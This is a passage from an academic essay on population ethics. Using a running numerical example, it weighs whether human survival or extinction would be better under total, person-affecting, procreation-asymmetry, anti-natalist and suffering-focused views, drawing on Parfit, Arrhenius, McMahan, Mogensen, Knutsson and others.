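This argument depends on how inequality is measured. Suppose one population has two people, with welfare of 10 and 20, and another has one person at 10 and 999 at 20. The larger population has 999 unequal pairs instead of one, so its summed inequality is 999 times as great. But the Gini coefficient, which adjusts for population size and average welfare, falls from about 0.17 to 0.0005. The larger population also contains 498,501 pairs of equals, which an egalitarian could count in its favour. Mogensen nevertheless finds it plausible that inequality adds up and that equal pairs have no positive value. He concludes that egalitarians may have to consider human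 survival less desirable for this reason. They could still favour it overall, since few of them think only equality matters.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Parfit hoped that someone would find a rule without any of these unwelcome implications, and called it Theory X. One of his own arguments suggests why nobody has. It starts with a million people at a welfare of 100, then adds 99 million at 1 without affecting anyone else. The new people have lives worth living, so this does not seem worse. A population of 100 million people who all have a welfare of 2 seems better than this combined population, because total welfare is higher, at 200 million instead of 199 million, and everyone is equal. If so, the original million were not a better population than the 100 million at 2. With enough people, the same argument works for lives with welfare as close to zero as you like.

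The average, critical-level and variable-value rules avoid the repugnant conclusion by rejecting the first step. The philosopher Theodore Sider constructed a rule that allows the first step and still avoids the conclusion. It gives full weight to the welfare of the best-off person and slightly less weight to that of each person further down. If each weight is the previous one divided by 1.1, a pair of people at 100 and 20 scores 118, while a pair both at 61 scores 116, despite having more total welfare. Sider constructed the rule to show that the combination was possible, and did not recommend it.

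Arrhenius later proved that there is no way out even if we ask for much less. His 2011 theorem has five conditions, which in plain words are:

1. If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one has the same welfare and is better off than everyone in the other, the first is better.
2. Giving enough people very good lives instead of barely good ones is at least as good as giving one other person a slight benefit.
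3. If one person is better off than many others, it is at least as good for that person to lose a little so that enough of the others can rise to the same level.
4. There is some number of miserable lives such that adding any number of lives worth living would be at least as good as adding them.
5. There is some number of excellent lives, and some number of terrible ones, such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones together with any number of lives barely worth living.

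No rule for ranking populations satisfies all five. The total rule breaks the fifth, because enough barely good lives outweigh any amount of misery. The average rule and positive critical levels break the fourth. Giving up utilitarianism does not help much, because similar theorems, Greaves notes, apply to what we ought to choose, even if we set aside which outcomes are better.

Accepting the repugnant conclusion and its close relatives would avoid every theorem of this kind. Thomas (2018), in *Some possibilities in population axiology*, also argues that some of the theorems use a condition that does not properly express egalitarian intuitions, and that the rest assume a finite number of small steps can lead from any level of welfare to any other. Someone who puts higher goods on a separate scale can deny that assumption.

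Someone unsure which rule is right could weigh them together. Greaves and Ord show in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that, as the number of lives grows, one way of doing this increasingly favours the same choices as the total and critical-level rules, even for someone who thinks those rules are unlikely to be true. Those two rules can still conflict over survival, as in the example when *c* is 9.

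Arrhenius's five conditions do not settle that disagreement, because none compares adding happy people with adding nobody. Each compares either populations of the same size or one set of added people with another. The view that extra happy lives never make an outcome better, for instance because nobody would miss out if they never existed, has to be argued for or against separately.

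## Rules that give priority to people who exist anyway

Many people would make large sacrifices to save a child's life but see no duty to have a child, however happy the child would be. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up this attitude by saying that we are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people. On this view, happiness matters because it is good for someone, and a person who never exists does not miss out on it.

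Philosophers call views based on this idea "person-affecting." On the strictest version, an outcome can be better or worse only for people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. The 1,000 billion later people in the running example will exist only if humanity survives, so they don't count, and neither does the gain of 8,000 billion units.

The example has so far left out the harm to people already alive. Suppose that extinction kills 8 billion people early and each loses 4 of their 10 units, for a total loss of 32 billion. On the strict version, cutting the risk by one in 100 million is then worth 320 units, as much as preventing 80 early deaths, compared with about 80,000 units on the total view. The strict version's figure is also the same whether humanity has a century ahead of it or a billion years.

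A rule that ignores the good lives of people who might be created also ignores the terrible ones. The philosopher David Heyd accepts a similar result, since he thinks that only people who exist at some time matter morally. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, objects that Heyd's position leaves no reason against creating someone who would spend decades in inescapable agony. McMahan finds that impossible to believe, and few people would disagree.

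### The non-identity problem

Another difficulty is the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous. McMahan gives a mild case of it. A couple want a child, but the woman has a condition that will leave any child she conceives with almost no sense of smell. Six weeks of medication would cure her, but the couple are impatient and conceive now. Most people think she should have taken the medication first, but it is hard to say for whose sake, because a child conceived six weeks later would have been a different person. The child they do have enjoys food less than other people, but has a life well worth living and could not have had a better one.

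On the strict version, the choice makes no moral difference to either child, because each child's existence depends on what the couple choose. Somewhat looser views judge each option by who would have a complaint about it. The child with the weak sense of smell would have none. If waiting is a nuisance, the parents would have a complaint about it, so on these views they should go ahead. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, calls this the narrow verdict. On a wide view, the couple should wait, because one child or the other will exist and the later one would have a better life.

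The problem grows with time, since most of what we do eventually changes who is born. Suppose a reform would double the welfare of the example's good lives from 10 to 20 but also replace all the later people with different people. The whole gain of 9,900 billion units counts on a wide view, and none of it counts on a narrow view. If the reform instead replaced the 10 billion people at −190 with others at 10, even a narrow view could support it, because people with terrible lives have a complaint about being created. The strict version would still give no reason for it.

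So the problem is most serious for the strict version and still serious for narrow views. Wide views avoid it by giving up the idea that a worse outcome must be worse for somebody, which was much of the slogan's appeal. A wide view can still be neutral about whether any later people exist.

### Counting only the bad lives

A natural repair is to count miserable lives. The procreation asymmetry holds that we have reason not to create miserable lives but no reason to create happy ones for their own sake. Narveson first discussed the idea in 1967, and McMahan later named it. Under the asymmetry, the happiness in a life still counts toward whether that life is worth living, whereas negative utilitarianism gives weight only to suffering.

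Read naively, the asymmetry favours extinction. In the example, the good lives count for nothing and the terrible lives count for −1,900 billion units, far more than the 32 billion the living would lose through extinction. On the total view, survival stopped being worthwhile only when five in a hundred later people had terrible lives. Here, if the living are unaffected, one terrible life is enough to make extinction better. The philosopher Nils Holtug pressed this objection in 2004, imagining a last generation that would be equally happy with or without children. Some of their many descendants would surely be miserable, and the happy lives of the others would not count in favour of having children.

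Knutsson points out that Holtug's cases should vary only in welfare. If someone objects to the empty world because it has no music, that objection does not by itself show a fault in the asymmetry.

Mogensen (2021) points out in *Do not go gentle* that Holtug's conclusion follows only if adding something neutral to something bad always leaves a bad total, and that defenders of the asymmetry already have grounds to deny this.

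The grounds come from asking what "neutral" means. Suppose one person exists at 5, and we could add a second person at either 5 or 6. If adding a happy person left the outcome exactly as good as before, both additions would be exactly as good as no addition, and so exactly as good as each other. But 6 is plainly better for the second person than 5. Neutrality must therefore mean that the larger population is neither better than the smaller one, nor worse, nor exactly as good. Now compare three outcomes:

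| | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody added | 5 | never exists | never exists |
| Two drab lives added | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| A bad life and a good life added | 5 | −1 | 5 |

The last outcome seems better than the middle one, because the third person gains 4 and the second loses only 2. If adding nobody were better than the last outcome, it would also be better than the middle one. But under the asymmetry, it isn't better than the middle one, which adds only lives worth living. So adding a bad life together with a good one need not make things worse. Broome calls this sort of neutrality greedy, because it can keep something bad from making the outcome worse. He sees this as a reason to reject neutrality, while Mogensen uses it to defend the asymmetry against Holtug.

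The same argument applies to the running example. If all 1,000 billion later people had a welfare of 1, the asymmetry implies that this drab future would be no worse than extinction. The example's future seems better than the drab one, since 990 billion people gain 9 units each and 10 billion lose 191 each, for a total gain of 8,910 billion and a total loss of 1,910 billion. If so, extinction is not better than the example's future either. Anyone who thinks gains to the fortunate cannot justify lowering others to −190 will deny that the example's future is better than the drab one, and so reject the argument.

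Mogensen acknowledges in his longer report on human survival that greedy neutrality can cancel out good things too. In the example, it cancels out the good of preventing 8 billion early deaths. Suppose that everyone alive dies early, as in the extinction, but 1,000 billion people somehow follow them, all with a welfare of 10. Compared with the example's surviving future, the later people are better off by 2,000 billion units and the living are worse off by only 32 billion, so this third future seems better. Yet it differs from extinction only in containing extra happy people, so under neutrality it is not better than extinction. The surviving future therefore cannot be better than extinction either. This implies that killing everyone alive would not make things worse, which few people drawn to Narveson's slogan would want to accept.

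### The asymmetry as a rule for choosing

Thomas avoids that result by asking what we ought to choose, without first ranking the outcomes. He borrows the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that merely justify it. On his view, the good lives of later people cannot require us to create them, but they might justify creating a population that will include some bad lives. In *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*, Pummer builds a person-affecting view on nearly the same distinction. He holds that the suffering in a life can require us not to create it, while the happiness in a life can only permit us to create it.

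One of the theories that Thomas works out compares two options by adding up three effects:

- the change in welfare for people who exist either way
- where both options create new people, the difference in welfare between equal numbers of them
- the welfare of any surplus people in the larger option, but only if it is negative overall

In the example, all 1,000 billion later people are surplus. Their total welfare is positive, so it doesn't count, and the theory favours survival because of the 32 billion units at stake for the living. If six in every hundred later people had terrible lives, the total welfare of the surplus people would be −2,000 billion units. All of that would count, and the theory would favour extinction. The theory treats McMahan's couple as a wide view does, because they would create one child either way.

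It is also what Thomas calls a hard view, because it forbids making people who exist anyway worse off if the only benefit is the creation of happy people. Living people could make sacrifices for humanity's survival only up to what that survival is worth to them. A soft view would permit larger sacrifices without requiring them.

Real choices involve risk, which existing versions of the asymmetry handled badly. In an example from Thomas, a possible person, Eve, would have a welfare of 100 if a coin landed heads or tails and −1 if it landed on its edge. A rule that minimizes expected harm would forbid creating her, because it counts a life below zero as a harm but not the absence of a life at 100. Since anyone's life might turn out badly, the rule would in effect forbid having children. Thomas proposes judging such lives by their expected welfare, which makes creating Eve permissible. If a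 later person in the running example has a 99% chance of a life at 10 and a 1% chance of one at −190, the expected welfare is 8, so creating that person is also permissible.

The theory still has an awkward feature, which shows up when there are more than two options:

| | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 100 | never exists | never exists |
| Option 2 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| Option 3 | 95 | 125 | 125 |

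If only options 1 and 2 are available, we should choose 2, because Adam gains and nobody loses. Between 2 and 3 we should choose 3, because the same people exist and have 30 more units in total. But between 1 and 3, on a hard view we should choose 1, because Adam would otherwise lose 5 units for the sake of people who need never exist. Each option therefore loses to another, in a cycle that can also occur in elections, and Thomas borrows a method from voting theory to pick a winner. Someone who thinks that "better than" cannot be cyclic will conclude that these are not judgements about which outcome is better, and Thomas agrees.

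The far future still matters on views of this kind. Many of them would require people now alive to make sacrifices to reduce the number and severity of bad future lives, and some would require sacrifices to improve later lives in other ways. But they do not require anyone to make sure that there are later lives.

### Are reasons to benefit people like promises?

None of this explains why happy and miserable lives should count so differently. The best-known explanation, in Frick's *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'* (2014), starts from promises. If I make a promise, I have a reason to keep it. That gives me no reason to make promises just so that I can keep them, but it does give me a reason not to make one I know I will break.

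Frick thinks our reasons to give people good lives have a conditional form: if someone exists, that person's life should go well. We can comply by creating a happy person or by creating nobody, and we fail only if we create a miserable person. He blames the usual difficulties on the assumption that welfare is something to promote, so that adding people would be a way of getting more of it. He also uses the account to solve the non-identity problem (Frick 2020, *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*). A couple need not have a child, but if they have one, they should choose the option on which their child's life goes better.

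Bykvist and Campbell (2025) criticize Frick's account in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, but find it more plausible than earlier attempts. Other critics question the step from caring about people to having no reason to create them. Aaron (2022) accepts for the sake of argument that beneficence means acting for people's sake, but denies that this implies we have no reason to create happy lives. He also argues that the parallels with promising and similar cases fail. *Against Conditional Beneficence* makes the related charge that Frick shifts between two distinctions when he contrasts reasons to bring about valuable things with reasons that concern the people who bear the value.

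The parallel with promises has another weakness when applied to extinction. Keeping 99 promises does not make up for breaking the hundredth. If happy lives were like kept promises in this way, the 990 billion good lives could not offset the terrible ones, and Holtug's objection would apply again. Frick denies that his view leads to anti-natalism, the position that we should not create new people. Like Mogensen, he rejects the assumption that something bad plus something neutral must be bad, but the parallel gives him little support for rejecting it.

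### McMahan and Roberts on the people who never exist

McMahan, who named the asymmetry, now rejects the half of it about happy lives. In *Human Extinction and the Morality of Procreation* (2025), he grants that extinction would frustrate the interests of people alive at the time, and perhaps of people already dead. But he attributes most of its badness to the loss of future good lives, as he did with the infertility pill. This view requires that we have a reason to create people just because their lives would be good.

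One of his two main arguments for such a reason appeals to parity. A great deal is at stake for both a possible miserable child and a possible happy one, so if the misery counts against creating the first, the happiness should count in favour of creating the second. Roberts accepts that both children matter and that both can lose something, but she proposes that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. The miserable child's loss therefore counts, while the happy child's does not, because the happy child loses only by never existing.

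Roberts supports this with the example of a kitten. If I leave the kitten in my hands to suffer, I cannot make up for it by creating a different, happy kitten, or even twenty of them. McMahan could agree about the kitten without accepting her principle. He thinks the reason to benefit someone by creating them is weaker than the reason to benefit someone who exists anyway, and weaker still compared with the reason not to inflict an equal harm. By contrast, he thinks the reason not to create a miserable life is about as strong as the reason not to inflict the same misery on an existing person. Roberts replies that people who hold such views tend not to say how many happy kittens would be enough if twenty are not.

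Whether the reasons favor survival or extinction can depend on how much we discount the happiness of new people. Suppose we add up the reasons in the running example, counting misery in full. If the happiness of new people gets half weight, the good lives are worth 4,950 billion and the total favors survival by 3,050 billion. At a tenth, they are worth 990 billion and the total favors extinction by 910 billion. The two sides balance at a weight of about 19%.

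McMahan argues that if the reason to create happy people is weak, extinction is less bad than many of us believe, but if it is strong, people have a duty to have children far more often than most of us would accept. He concedes that his view may imply the sadistic conclusion but still considers the view the most plausible one available.

In his other argument, we could populate a distant planet where most people would have lives well worth living and a much smaller number would have bad ones. The asymmetry seems to forbid populating it, and even Roberts finds that hard to accept. But she argues that we can permit it without letting one person's happiness make up for another's misery. For each possible person, coming into existence is a gamble with very good odds, and parents may take a similar gamble for a child they already have if the child would otherwise have a welfare of zero.

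That defence covers the choice but not its result. Roberts still thinks the populated world would be worse than the empty one, because some people in it are miserable and nobody in the empty one has lost anything that counts. Her neutrality about extinction therefore applies only to futures in which all the extra people are happy. If extinction harmed nobody alive, she would have to rank it above the example's future in which humanity survives, which includes 10 billion terrible lives, even though she would permit us to choose survival. If extinction killed people early, the principle behind this ranking would no longer apply, because the empty world would be worse for them.

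Roberts shows that McMahan needs the further premise that losses to people who never exist count like other losses. She tries to show only that denying this premise is a credible option, not that the premise is false. People who are confident that extinction would be among the worst possible events may reasonably treat that confidence as evidence for the premise, while people who are more confident about the kitten can treat that as evidence against it.

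### Benatar's argument that birth is always a harm

The South African philosopher David Benatar applies an asymmetry of the same kind within a single life, and concludes that coming into existence always harms the person who does. He compares the pains and pleasures in a life with their absence if the person never exists:

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | bad | its absence is good |
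| Pleasure | good | its absence is not bad |

In the top row, never existing is better. In the bottom row, Benatar says, existing has no advantage, because an absent pleasure is bad only if it deprives someone. So every life with any pain in it is a net harm to the person living it, even a blissful life whose only pain is a single pinprick. In the running example, survival would harm all the people at 10 as well as those at −190, provided the people at 10 suffered at all.

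Benatar's argument depends mostly on the claim about absent pleasures, which he defends as an explanation of some common judgements. We think it wrong to create miserable people but see no duty to create happy ones. We feel sad for people who suffer in a distant country, and we do not mourn the happy people who could have lived on an uninhabited island. But Frick's conditional reasons would also explain the lack of a duty to create happy people, and so might McMahan's view that we have only a weak reason to create them. We may also fail to mourn the absent islanders simply because there is nobody in particular to mourn.

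The table also seems to change its standard from one row to the next. If we ask what is good or bad for the person who never exists, the absence of pain is no benefit, since nobody enjoys it. It may be good impersonally, but by that standard the absence of pleasure looks bad. McMahan similarly asks Christopher Belshaw, another opponent of starting new lives, why there is not even a weak impersonal reason to produce happiness if there is one to prevent suffering in someone who does not yet exist.

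One can accept something very close to Benatar's asymmetry and still reject his conclusion. In *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, Nebel argues that a miserable life is worse for a person than never existing, but a happy life is not better. He explains this by treating some goods as conditional, and argues that the asymmetry does not have unacceptable anti-natalist implications.

Mogensen grants every judgment in Benatar's table but rejects the inference Benatar draws from them. The argument compares two possible lives, each with two periods. The first has welfare of 5 in one period and −1 in the other, and Benatar must say that never existing would be better for that person. The second has a mild pleasure of 1 in each period and no pain. Benatar says explicitly that we should be indifferent between a painless life and never existing. But the first life seems better than the second.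 If so, the first life cannot be worse than never existing. Benatar has again assumed that a bad thing plus a neutral thing must be bad.

This does not affect his separate claim that most human lives contain far more suffering than people admit. But to save the argument based on the table, he would apparently have to deny that it can ever be better for someone to go through pain at one time for the sake of greater happiness at another. That is hard to believe even for a critic of procreation such as Belshaw, who accepts that it can be rational to have a debilitating operation in order to live longer.

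## How much suffering should count against happiness

A painful operation can be worthwhile because the patient who suffers also gets the extra years of life. In the running example, the 10 billion people with terrible lives get nothing from the 990 billion good ones. The total of 8,000 billion units still gives a unit of suffering the same weight as a unit of happiness. Suffering-focused views give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness.

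The mildest of them multiplies suffering by a fixed number, k, before subtracting it. Threshold views hold that some suffering is so extreme that no amount of happiness for others could compensate for it. Negative utilitarianism counts only suffering. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the good lives in the example contain no suffering and the terrible ones no happiness:

| View | Value of the later lives |
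|---|---|
| Equal weight | 9,900 − 1,900 = +8,000 billion |
| Suffering counts 3 times | 9,900 − 5,700 = +4,200 billion |
| Suffering counts 10 times | 9,900 − 19,000 = −9,100 billion |
| Threshold at −100 | worse than no later lives, however many are good |
| Threshold at −200 | +8,000 billion |
| Negative utilitarianism | −1,900 billion |

### A fixed extra weight

If suffering has a fixed weight of k relative to happiness, the later lives are worth 9,900 − 1,900k billion units, which is negative once k exceeds about 5.2. With equal weighting, survival became worthless only when five in a hundred later people had terrible lives. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, about one in 190 is enough, and if it counts a hundred times as much, about one in 1,900.

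The badness of suffering is easy to count twice. The figure of −190 already reflects how bad these lives are for the people who live them. A weight k above 1 implies that suffering matters more morally than its badness for the sufferer would suggest. Someone moved only by how dreadful torture is should perhaps put the terrible lives at −1,000 and leave k at 1.

The weight also has odd effects if it applies to suffering within good lives. Suppose each life at 10 consists of 12 units of happiness and 2 of suffering. Total suffering is then 3,880 billion, and survival stops being worthwhile at a weight of about 3.1. At a weight of 7, each of these lives counts as −2, so it makes the world worse even though it is well worth living for the person living it.

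A fixed weight does not avoid the very repugnant conclusion. It only increases the number of lives at 0.1 needed to make up for one terrible life, from 1,900 to 9,500 if suffering counts five times. People who think no number of such lives should be enough need a threshold instead.

### Suffering that no happiness could outweigh

In *Pessimism about the Future*, the philosopher Roger Crisp imagines an asteroid that would instantly destroy all sentient life on Earth and prevent it from ever evolving again. He argues that it is not unreasonable to think the collision would be good overall, though he does not claim that it would be. One hour of severe torture by electric shock is enough for his argument, because he thinks that perhaps no amount of happiness, achievement or beauty could outweigh it.

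Many people already think that no amount of a lesser good or bad can match some greater one. They may think that no number of cold lemonades is worth as much as reading a Jane Austen novel, or that no number of years with a sore hangnail is as bad as a year of agony. Crisp sees no reason to rule out that some bads, similarly, can't be outweighed by any amount of a good.

The best-known objection to the view that no happiness can outweigh extreme suffering uses a series of hours, running from torture to a hangnail, each slightly less painful than the one before. If no happiness can outweigh the first hour but some can outweigh the last, then somewhere in between, a slight increase in pain must make an hour impossible to outweigh. Crisp compares this to baldness. We know that a smooth head is bald and a shaggy one is not, without knowing which hair marks the boundary. But this mostly explains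 why we can't find the boundary. Very little depends on whether one more hair makes someone bald, whereas here a slight increase in pain would decide whether a trillion happy lives could ever make up for the hour.

Another objection involves dividing the hour of torture into 3,600 separate seconds, scattered across an enormously long and happy life. It might be reasonable to choose a painless death over a continuous hour of torture followed by such a life, but choosing death to avoid the scattered seconds looks like a mistake. Crisp replies that torture also involves dread, humiliation and despair, which nobody can grasp by imagining one second at a time. That seems right, and it suggests that a threshold has to apply to whole episodes or lives rather than to moments of pain.

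Hardly anyone who argues about whether happiness can outweigh extreme suffering has been tortured. Crisp suggests that people who have been might be more likely to accept a threshold beyond which it can't, though he offers no survey. Even they may not remember the pain accurately. The writer Harriet Martineau, who had an excruciating tumour, reported that once a pain had gone she could remember that it had occurred but not how it felt. We are also bad at imagining a trillion happy lives, which may lead us to undervalue them. On the other hand, we may be too ready to think happiness outweighs suffering, because evolution would not have favoured creatures who thought life wasn't worth its pain. Many of the pleasures for which people accept suffering also relieve hunger, boredom or loneliness, so those choices may not show how much people value pleasure itself.

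In Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", the happiness of a whole city depends on the misery of one child in a cellar, and many readers sympathize with the citizens who leave. *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen 2022) argues that this sympathy need not support a threshold. Leaving does nothing for the child, and Mogensen thinks the citizens are refusing to take part in a wrong, which need not involve any view about how much happiness it takes to outweigh suffering. He then imagines that the child lives in a far-off country and the city's happiness doesn't depend on her suffering, but rescuing her would destroy the city. His original reaction disappears in this version, though the philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld, considering a similar case from William James, says that his own remains.

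### Mogensen's argument for a threshold

Mogensen also shows how to derive a threshold from two premises that many people find plausible, although he doesn't endorse the result. The first is that the existence of ten billion people who live long lives of unbroken agony would be worse than that of any number of people whose lives are almost, but not quite, worth living. The second is that enough bad lives can always outweigh any number of good ones, even if each bad life is almost worth living.

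The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose one tortured life were no worse than 1,000 barely bad ones. Ten billion tortured lives would then be no worse than ten trillion barely bad ones, which contradicts the first premise. The same reasoning works for any number in place of 1,000, so one tortured life must be worse than any number of barely bad lives.
2. By the second premise, some number of barely bad lives would outweigh all the good lives in any future, however many there are.
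3. One tortured life is worse than all those barely bad lives, so it outweighs the good lives too.

The proof assumes that we can compare any two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that lives our choice does not affect make no difference to the comparison. Without the first assumption, the proof still supports the weaker conclusion that some number of tortured lives, such as ten billion (the number of terrible lives in the running example), outweighs any number of good ones. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10^28 future people. With that many people, the expected number of tortured lives stays below ten billion only if each person's chance of having one is under one in a billion billion.

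A total utilitarian can reject the first premise, since on the total view enough lives at −0.1 are worse than any given number at −190. Someone who already accepts the repugnant conclusion has little reason to reject this negative version of it. The argument is harder to answer for people who reject both. They could give up the second premise instead, as the two-scale view of higher goods allows. Declining to rank the agony against the barely bad lives does not help much, because it would still not be worse for all sentient life to end than for it to continue if enough tortured lives lay ahead.

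Accepting the threshold creates other problems. It violates the second of Arrhenius's five conditions, since a slight benefit that lifts one person above the threshold would matter more than giving any number of people excellent lives. Mogensen notes that if the threshold is very low, we might doubt that anyone will ever fall below it, so the view need not favour extinction. But with the threshold at −200, a single life at −201 would be worse than a trillion lives at −199, because enough good lives could outweigh the trillion but not the one.

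Almost anything we do slightly changes the chance that someone will suffer terribly. If any such change took priority over any amount of happiness, happiness would hardly ever affect a decision. Ignoring very small chances would avoid this, but then the view's implications for extinction would depend on which chances are small enough to ignore.

### The world-destruction objection

Karl Popper, the philosopher most closely associated with negative utilitarianism, proposed replacing the greatest happiness principle with "The least amount of avoidable suffering for all". In *Negative Utilitarianism*, R. N. Smart (1958) replied with the example of a ruler who controls a weapon that can instantly and painlessly destroy the human race. People will certainly suffer if they go on living, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and the theory would make it the ruler's duty. Smart thought the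 theory had the same problem with ordinary murder, because the toothache and illness ahead of most people outweigh the brief pain of a stabbing.

Popper had two further principles, roughly that we should tolerate the tolerant and that there should be no tyranny. Smart thought a sincere negative utilitarian would have to override them. He reasoned that we oppose even kindly tyrants because tyranny leads to misery in the long run, and after extinction no one would be left to suffer it.

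Some later writers have changed the theory to avoid a duty to end all sentient life. Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023), for instance, replaces suffering with the frustration of needs. Threshold views are easier to defend because, as Mogensen states them, they only rank outcomes. Someone could think an empty world would be better and still hold that killing everyone to bring it about would be wrong.

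Knutsson's *The world destruction argument* (2019) defends negative utilitarianism more directly, by arguing that traditional utilitarianism has a parallel problem. In the running example, suppose that someone could painlessly kill everyone alive and replace them with others, so that each good later life had a welfare of 11 instead of 10. The living would lose 32 billion units and later people would gain 990 billion. A traditional utilitarian would have to call the killing right, even if the people killed were living in a paradise without suffering.

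Utilitarians could say that such killing would never be the best option in practice, or that good people should be firmly disposed against it. Knutsson argues that negative utilitarians can say the same, and that dispositions don't change which act would be right by the theory's own standard. He thinks his side has a slight advantage, because we more readily accept killing to prevent something worse, as when a vet puts down an injured animal, than killing to make room for extra happiness.

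Smart's ruler needs only a weapon, while the other killer also needs happier beings to replace those killed. Knutsson doubts that this makes the second case less realistic, because he thinks artificial intelligence is one of the most feasible causes of human extinction and might also lead to many more sentient beings. Smart's objection relies on an imaginary weapon, so it can hardly depend on how likely that weapon is.

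Knutsson's parallel about killing seems to hold. Negative and traditional utilitarianism both permit murdering everyone if that produces the best total, so someone who rejects the negative view for that reason should not find the traditional one much more acceptable. But the parallel does not extend to extinction without killing. Suppose the only suffering ahead in a paradise is one pinprick, and everyone peacefully decides to have no children. Negative utilitarianism still implies that it is better for this world to end before the pinprick, while traditional utilitarianism does not. Knutsson treats how much weight suffering deserves as largely separate from his argument about killing, but that question matters more for judging whether extinction would be bad.

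He himself thinks that positive well-being does not exist. When he examines experiences that people call pleasant, he finds relief or freedom from trouble, but nothing better than neutral. If he is right about everyone, there is no happiness to outweigh the pinprick. Most people will think they have felt something better than relief, and he concedes that the dispute may depend on basic judgements about how to classify experiences.

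In *Against negative utilitarianism*, Gustafsson (2022) agrees that many standard objections to negative utilitarianism have counterparts against classical utilitarianism, and looks for some that do not. In one of his cases, the first outcome contains a great deal of bliss and very many pinpricks, while the second contains torture but less total pain. Negative utilitarianism ranks the second outcome higher, although the first is better for everyone. In a reply, the Center for Reducing Suffering points out that many threshold versions of negative utilitarianism escape this objection because they treat torture as worse than any number of pinpricks.

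### Why few suffering-focused writers try to bring about extinction

Even someone who expects the human future to be bad may think extinction would be worse. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who argue that reducing extinction risk has positive expected value, suggest that if humans died out, other beings might settle space and cause more suffering than we would. If there is a 25% chance of that settlement in our absence, the suffering they cause would have to be more than four times as great as ours for human survival to be the lesser evil. If they arrived millions of years later and could reach less of the universe, it would have to be greater still. Nobody has good enough evidence to determine how likely other beings are to settle space or how much suffering they would cause compared with us.

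Their case also relies on our descendants having good values and the power to act on them. They assume that future agents will spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on opposed ones. If the ratio is 10, their estimate implies that humans would cause more suffering than they relieve elsewhere in the universe. Even good intentions may not be enough, because many people think a very good future needs several things together, such as freedom, knowledge and love as well as pleasure, while intense pain alone is enough to make a future bad. Humans could relieve the suffering of wild animals, but they might instead spread wildlife to other planets. Even a one-in-a-million chance of filling a million planets with wildlife would add as many animals, in expectation, as one more Earth.

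On a strongly suffering-focused view, then, human survival could be good or bad, and optimism about our descendants' values matters much less to the answer than it does on the total view. Moral uncertainty does not by itself restore the optimistic answer. Greaves and Ord found that the larger the population, the more the total view influences the choices of someone who is unsure which moral rule is right. But the stakes also grow with population on a view that adds up suffering without limit, so size alone does not favour giving happiness and suffering equal weight.

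None of this makes it sensible to seek extinction. Knutsson gives several reasons why killing everyone is unlikely to be the best way to reduce suffering:

- If only humans died, wild animals would go on suffering, perhaps in larger numbers, and nobody would be left to help them.
- Suffering beings could evolve again even if all sentient life on Earth died.
- People with unusual values achieve more by compromising with others than by fighting them.

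He also gives a stranger reason, based on theories of choice that treat an agent's decision as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will do. On these theories, someone who acts ruthlessly on an unpopular view should expect others to act ruthlessly on their own views.

A failed attempt to wipe out humanity could also leave survivors in a more violent world with worse values, and it would discredit the cause of reducing suffering. Anyone who gives some weight to ordinary prohibitions on killing has another reason not to try. Most of the practical reasons would disappear if someone had Smart's perfectly reliable weapon, so they don't fully answer his objection. But nobody has such a weapon, and a person with suffering-focused views can do far more good by trying to improve the futures in which humanity survives.

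### Measures against extinction and against suffering

Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, asks what this means for practical work on extinction. He sets aside general theories such as utilitarianism and starts from the ethics of imposing risks on other people. Driving a badly injured stranger to hospital a little too fast can be justified even though it slightly endangers pedestrians, but endangering them just to make somebody's pleasure more intense cannot. He calls a benefit "pure" if it does not reduce anything bad, and thinks it especially wrong to expose people to extreme harm without their consent for the sake of pure benefits to others.

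He argues that large-scale plans to fill the future with good lives have all of these features. The possible victims cannot consent, and they would not be the same individuals as the happy people, because a future that goes badly would contain different people from one that goes well. This is a problem for those who defend creating people by treating existence as a gamble with good odds for each person. If the person with the terrible life could never have had one of the good lives, that person's gamble had no good outcome.

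Knutsson thinks the deaths in an extinction would be terrible in the same way as deaths in any other disaster. But he sees nothing bad about the absence of later people, just as he sees nothing wrong with a lifeless planet. He concludes that people should generally pursue only those measures against extinction that also reduce, or at least do not increase, the risk of vast, severe suffering. Avoiding great wars, improving political institutions and some work on AI safety might qualify. He also recommends helping victims of wars of aggression in ways that strengthen their defences, since this relieves suffering now and may discourage later wars.

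The argument may also condemn acts that most people accept. Parents expose a child to the risk of a terrible life without the child's consent, and a doctor who saves a young patient may enable that patient to have descendants who suffer. Knutsson accepts that saving lives enables such harms. He suggests that deciding not to create someone may not count as imposing a risk, even if others would have benefited from that person's existence. Someone who thinks we have a reason to create happy people will still see a loss in not creating them.

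People can accept his practical advice without accepting all of the theory behind it. In the running example, raising humanity's chance of survival by one in 100 million is worth 80,000 units if suffering and happiness count equally. If humanity survives anyway, raising 400 later people from −190 to 10 units each would be worth the same. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, raising the chance of survival makes things worse by 91,000 units, while helping the 400 people is worth 764,000.

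## Estimating whether future lives would be good

The running example assumes that of every 100 later people, 99 have lives at 10 and one has a life at −190. One way to check such guesses is to measure how lives go today and scale the result up. The other main way is to ask what the people who shape the future will want and how much of it they will get. Both methods estimate the amounts of happiness and suffering, not how much weight to give suffering.

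### Human lives today

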